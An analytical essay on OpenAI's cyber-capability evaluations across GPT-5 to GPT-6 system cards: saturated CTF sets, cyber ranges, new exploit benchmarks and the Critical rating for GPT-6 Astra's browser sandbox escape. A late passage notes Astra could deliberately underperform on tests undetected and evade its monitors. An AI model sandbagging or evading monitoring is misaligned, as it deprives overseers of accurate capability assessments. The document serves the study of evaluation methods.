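OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High because it had reached the threshold on all three cyber tests, so the rating didn't depend on its exact capture-the-flag score. The other tests show more about how it differed from GPT-5.3-Codex, though their results are mixed. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 73% of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios, compared with 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. But it solved 5 of the 11 challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage operations, where GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none.

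### The professional tier at its ceiling

In April, OpenAI skipped the CTF test for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of GPT-5.5 that uses extra computing power in parallel, because GPT-5.5 had already saturated the test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The score on the professional tier had risen from 27% for GPT-5 to its ceiling in less than nine months.

That ceiling applies to pass@12, so GPT-5.5 may still have failed many of its individual attempts. Pass@1 scores might have shown a difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but OpenAI didn't report them for this test.

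The professional tier could still rank weaker models. GPT-5.5 Instant is a faster model that OpenAI deploys at low reasoning effort, so it does little reasoning before answering. For the tests in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran it at much higher effort to find its maximum capability. It scored between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 on both the professional tier and CVE-Bench.

GPT-5.5 Instant also came between the other two models on the cyber range, with a pass rate of 76.9% against 69.2% and 92.3%. But it failed a basic scenario that both of them passed, which involved finding a usable communication channel from a newly compromised machine. A CTF ranking couldn't show this failure. OpenAI considered GPT-5.5 Instant significantly less capable than GPT-5.5 because it did poorly on long tasks.

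Those range percentages can also mislead anyone comparing system cards. GPT-5.5's score fell from 93.3% in April to 92.3% in May, although none of its results changed, because OpenAI had removed two scenarios that the model passed, leaving 13. One was Simple Privilege Escalation, which no model could solve unaided in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI attributed the removal to "heavy saturation".

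### Sixty-three challenges without tiers

OpenAI replaced the CTF set for GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna models, writing that models had fully saturated most of the original challenges. The new set had 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. OpenAI no longer divided them into tiers, though it still called them "competitive professional level" challenges.

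Sol's 96.7% therefore doesn't continue the series that ran from 27% to 76%. From lowest to highest, the models ranked GPT-5.4, Luna, GPT-5.5, Terra and Sol on the new set. GPT-5.5 had been at the ceiling in April and now had two models above it, so the harder challenges did restore some room to measure improvement, but Sol's score in the same release left almost none.

Choosing challenges by one model's failures also makes the set unfair to that model. Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex had a 10% chance of solving a certain challenge on each attempt. It would fail 16 times in a row 19% of the time, which would make the challenge look like one it can't solve. But in twelve new attempts, it would have a 72% chance of solving the challenge at least once. A low score for GPT-5.3-Codex on these 63 challenges would therefore partly reflect bad luck during the selection and exaggerate the gap between it and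 later models.

OpenAI didn't state how many attempts it allowed. The score can't be the percentage of the 63 challenges solved, because solving 60 would give 95.2% and solving 61 would give 96.8%. OpenAI must have given fractional credit, as the pass@12 formula does, or left out a few challenges.

OpenAI did find one new use for the CTF score. It ruled out the Critical level for Sol with a separate, much more demanding test, then extended that conclusion to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and scored lower on tests such as the CTF set. This is reasonable, since a model that struggles with known flaws is unlikely to be better at finding unknown ones. A ranking by CTF score can be wrong, though. In August 2025, the two GPT-5 models had nearly equal CTF scores, but the smaller one did better on the cyber range. The GPT-5.6 models ranked similarly on the CTF set and on ExploitGym, a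 test of writing working exploits, which makes the inference safer.

For the August update of Luna, OpenAI listed two tests for the High level, the CTF set and CVE-Bench. Luna passed the threshold on the CTF set but missed it on CVE-Bench, yet OpenAI still treated it as High, as it had the July version. Under the old rule that a High model must excel on every test, the CVE-Bench result would have ruled out a High rating. OpenAI seems to have stopped applying that rule strictly, at least where doing so would have lowered a rating.

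### The tests that took over

Once models were passing the tests for High, OpenAI still had to determine whether any had reached Critical. It first used VulnLMP, an internal test that it reported for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In this test, the model searches widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, for flaws that nobody has pointed out to it, and tries to turn them into exploits. Both models searched for several days and found promising memory errors, but neither produced a complete working exploit. On one flaw, Sol gained some control over the program, while GPT-5.5 had only made it crash.

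OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires VulnLMP along with the CTF set and CVE-Bench. Six automated tests replaced them:

- **ExploitBench** has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the description and the patch, and earns credit for each step towards running its own code. Astra got the full score even at the lowest reasoning effort.
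- **An internal version of ExploitBench** uses only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded on 31.5%.
- **ExploitGym**, which OpenAI credits to researchers at UC Berkeley working with several AI companies, has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must build an attack that runs code on a remote target. Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reached 30.3%.
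- **SEC-Bench Pro** asks the model to find 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines. Astra found 85.4%.
- **SRE-Bench** tests reverse engineering on 262 program files made from 19 private programs. Astra solved 99.2% in four attempts.
- **Sandbox Bench**, also internal, has 22 targets such as file readers and network proxies. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets.

These results show how well the new tests separate models, including the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that followed later in September:

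| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | In a chart only | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | 31.5% | Much lower than Astra | 5.5% | 0% |
| ExploitGym | Above GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 85.4% | 79.1% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Astra, OpenAI's best model, already scores at or near the maximum on ExploitBench and SRE-Bench, two of the tests OpenAI used to replace saturated ones. Both remain useful for smaller models. Sandbox Bench separates Astra from the other three models but can't rank those three.

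Contamination also affected the new tests. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to run its code. OpenAI warned that such memories may have inflated the scores. The fall from 100% to 31.5% on recent flaws overstates this effect, because ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, while OpenAI described the 31.5% on its internal test as a success rate. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit.

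Although the CTF set was retired, ExploitGym and Sandbox Bench still use the CTF format, in which the model proves its success by recovering a flag. ExploitGym creates a new flag for each run and cuts off the internet, so the model can't look the flag up or remember it. A second AI agent then checks that the model exploited the intended flaw. These precautions address the copied flags and unforeseen shortcuts that made the old scores hard to interpret.

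### Why known challenges couldn't show Critical capability

To reach Critical, a model has to develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

CTF organisers know the flaws in their challenges and at least rough solutions to them, so a model that solves every challenge has only matched their knowledge. To find a zero-day, it has to discover a flaw that the software's developers missed.

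Making the challenges harder doesn't remove this difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on challenges that OpenAI had picked for their difficulty, but it couldn't complete an exploit in VulnLMP. OpenAI thought Sol searched broadly enough but lacked judgement about which leads deserved more work and which crashes were useless to an attacker. A CTF challenge hardly tests that judgement, because its designer has already chosen the lead. Sol and Astra would presumably both score close to 100% on the 63 challenges, even though Sol is rated High and Astra Critical.

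OpenAI's main evidence for Astra came from experiments on real software. Its experts gave the model a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then supervised it only to ensure safety and check its results. They weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once.

Astra's system card reports that the model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. This took 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In at most 12 hours, it also found an unknown flaw in a hardened operating system and used it to gain greater control of the machine.

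These directly demonstrate what the first route to Critical describes, so they are much better evidence than any CTF percentage. They are weaker evidence for the "many" in that description, because OpenAI described only two hardened targets in detail. It withheld their names to protect users who hadn't yet updated.

Irregular's results only partly support the rating. Its FrontierCyber test uses current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says the test contains "no planted vulnerabilities and no predefined exploit paths". Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges at the top level, Elite.

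Irregular may have used harder targets or given the model less time and fewer helpers. Astra's failures in those tests don't invalidate its two successes in OpenAI's, because a model needs to break a target only once to show that it can. The failures do suggest that Astra couldn't break every hardened system, but the definition doesn't require that. OpenAI's rating seems justified, though the published evidence for "many" is weaker than the evidence for "hardened". OpenAI said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, whereas it had said only that it couldn't rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex.

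### The UK AI Security Institute's tiers

The UK AI Security Institute has its own CTF-style tasks. There are 95 of them, in four levels of difficulty. By spring 2026, leading models had saturated the easier levels, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the lower-difficulty tasks. The expert level was still informative, according to the results that OpenAI published in April:

| Expert-level tasks | One attempt | Solved at least once in five attempts |
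|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |

On a single attempt, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is 14 points. Some accounts give a gap of 19 points by comparing 52.4% for GPT-5.4 with 71.4% for GPT-5.5, but in OpenAI's card, 71.4% is GPT-5.4's score with five attempts.

Even that gap is uncertain. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the expert level had about 21 tasks, each worth nearly five points. The two models' margins of error overlap widely. Because both models faced the same tasks, the comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests, but it isn't conclusive. The institute described GPT-5.5 as the strongest model overall on its narrow tasks, with a lead within the margin of error.

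By July, models were close to the maximum score on the expert level too. OpenAI reported 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85% for GPT-5.5, which had earlier scored 66.7%. GPT-5.5 itself hadn't improved, so the institute must have changed the tasks, the number of attempts or other settings. In April, it had noticed that models kept doing better with larger token limits, up to the 50 million tokens it allowed per attempt.

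The institute's cyber ranges separated these models more clearly. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.4 never finished it. In the July results, GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. The institute concluded that Sol could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in.

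Sol didn't finish a second range, Doing Life, which adds protections such as antivirus software on every machine. OpenAI reports that Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts and that GPT-5.5 got that far in 1 of 10. The institute considers the two ranges similar in difficulty overall.

OpenAI explained in April that the institute builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real systems, such as unpatched software and reused login details. A model has to find and combine several of them across a network, but it probably doesn't need a zero-day. The test networks are also smaller and simpler than real companies' networks, so finishing a range would be only weak evidence of Critical capability.

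### Keeping an old test or retiring it

OpenAI had good reasons to stop using CTF scores for its ratings. If every new leading model scores about 97%, the result can't change anyone's assessment of the risk. The challenges are public, so contamination gets worse each year. Readers may also take a score near 100% to mean that a model can break into nearly anything, or a flat score to mean that progress has stopped.

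One reason to keep the test is that it takes less expert time. The attack on the browser took Astra 41 hours in total, with experts supervising. A CTF set runs automatically and has a clear pass mark, so a company can run it on every small or fast model it releases. The score was still informative for those models in July 2026, when it distinguished between Luna, Terra and Sol.

An old test can also reveal a faulty measurement. If a model as strong as Astra scored 60% on challenges that its predecessor nearly always solved, the testers would know that something was wrong with the harness, that the model was refusing, or that it was underperforming on purpose. The last is plausible, since Astra could deliberately do badly on tests undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. A score that is too low is much easier to overlook on a hard new test, because nobody knows what the score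 should be.

Continuity is a weaker argument for keeping the CTF set, since OpenAI had already broken the series twice by changing the challenges. ExploitBench and SEC-Bench Pro now rank the smaller models at least as well, and other researchers can run them. OpenAI could still have made the transition easier to follow by reporting a final CTF result. In the same card, it reported final results for its two retired biology tests and explained what had gone wrong with them. It didn't do this for the CTF set, so no GPT-6 model has a published score that links it to the earlier results.
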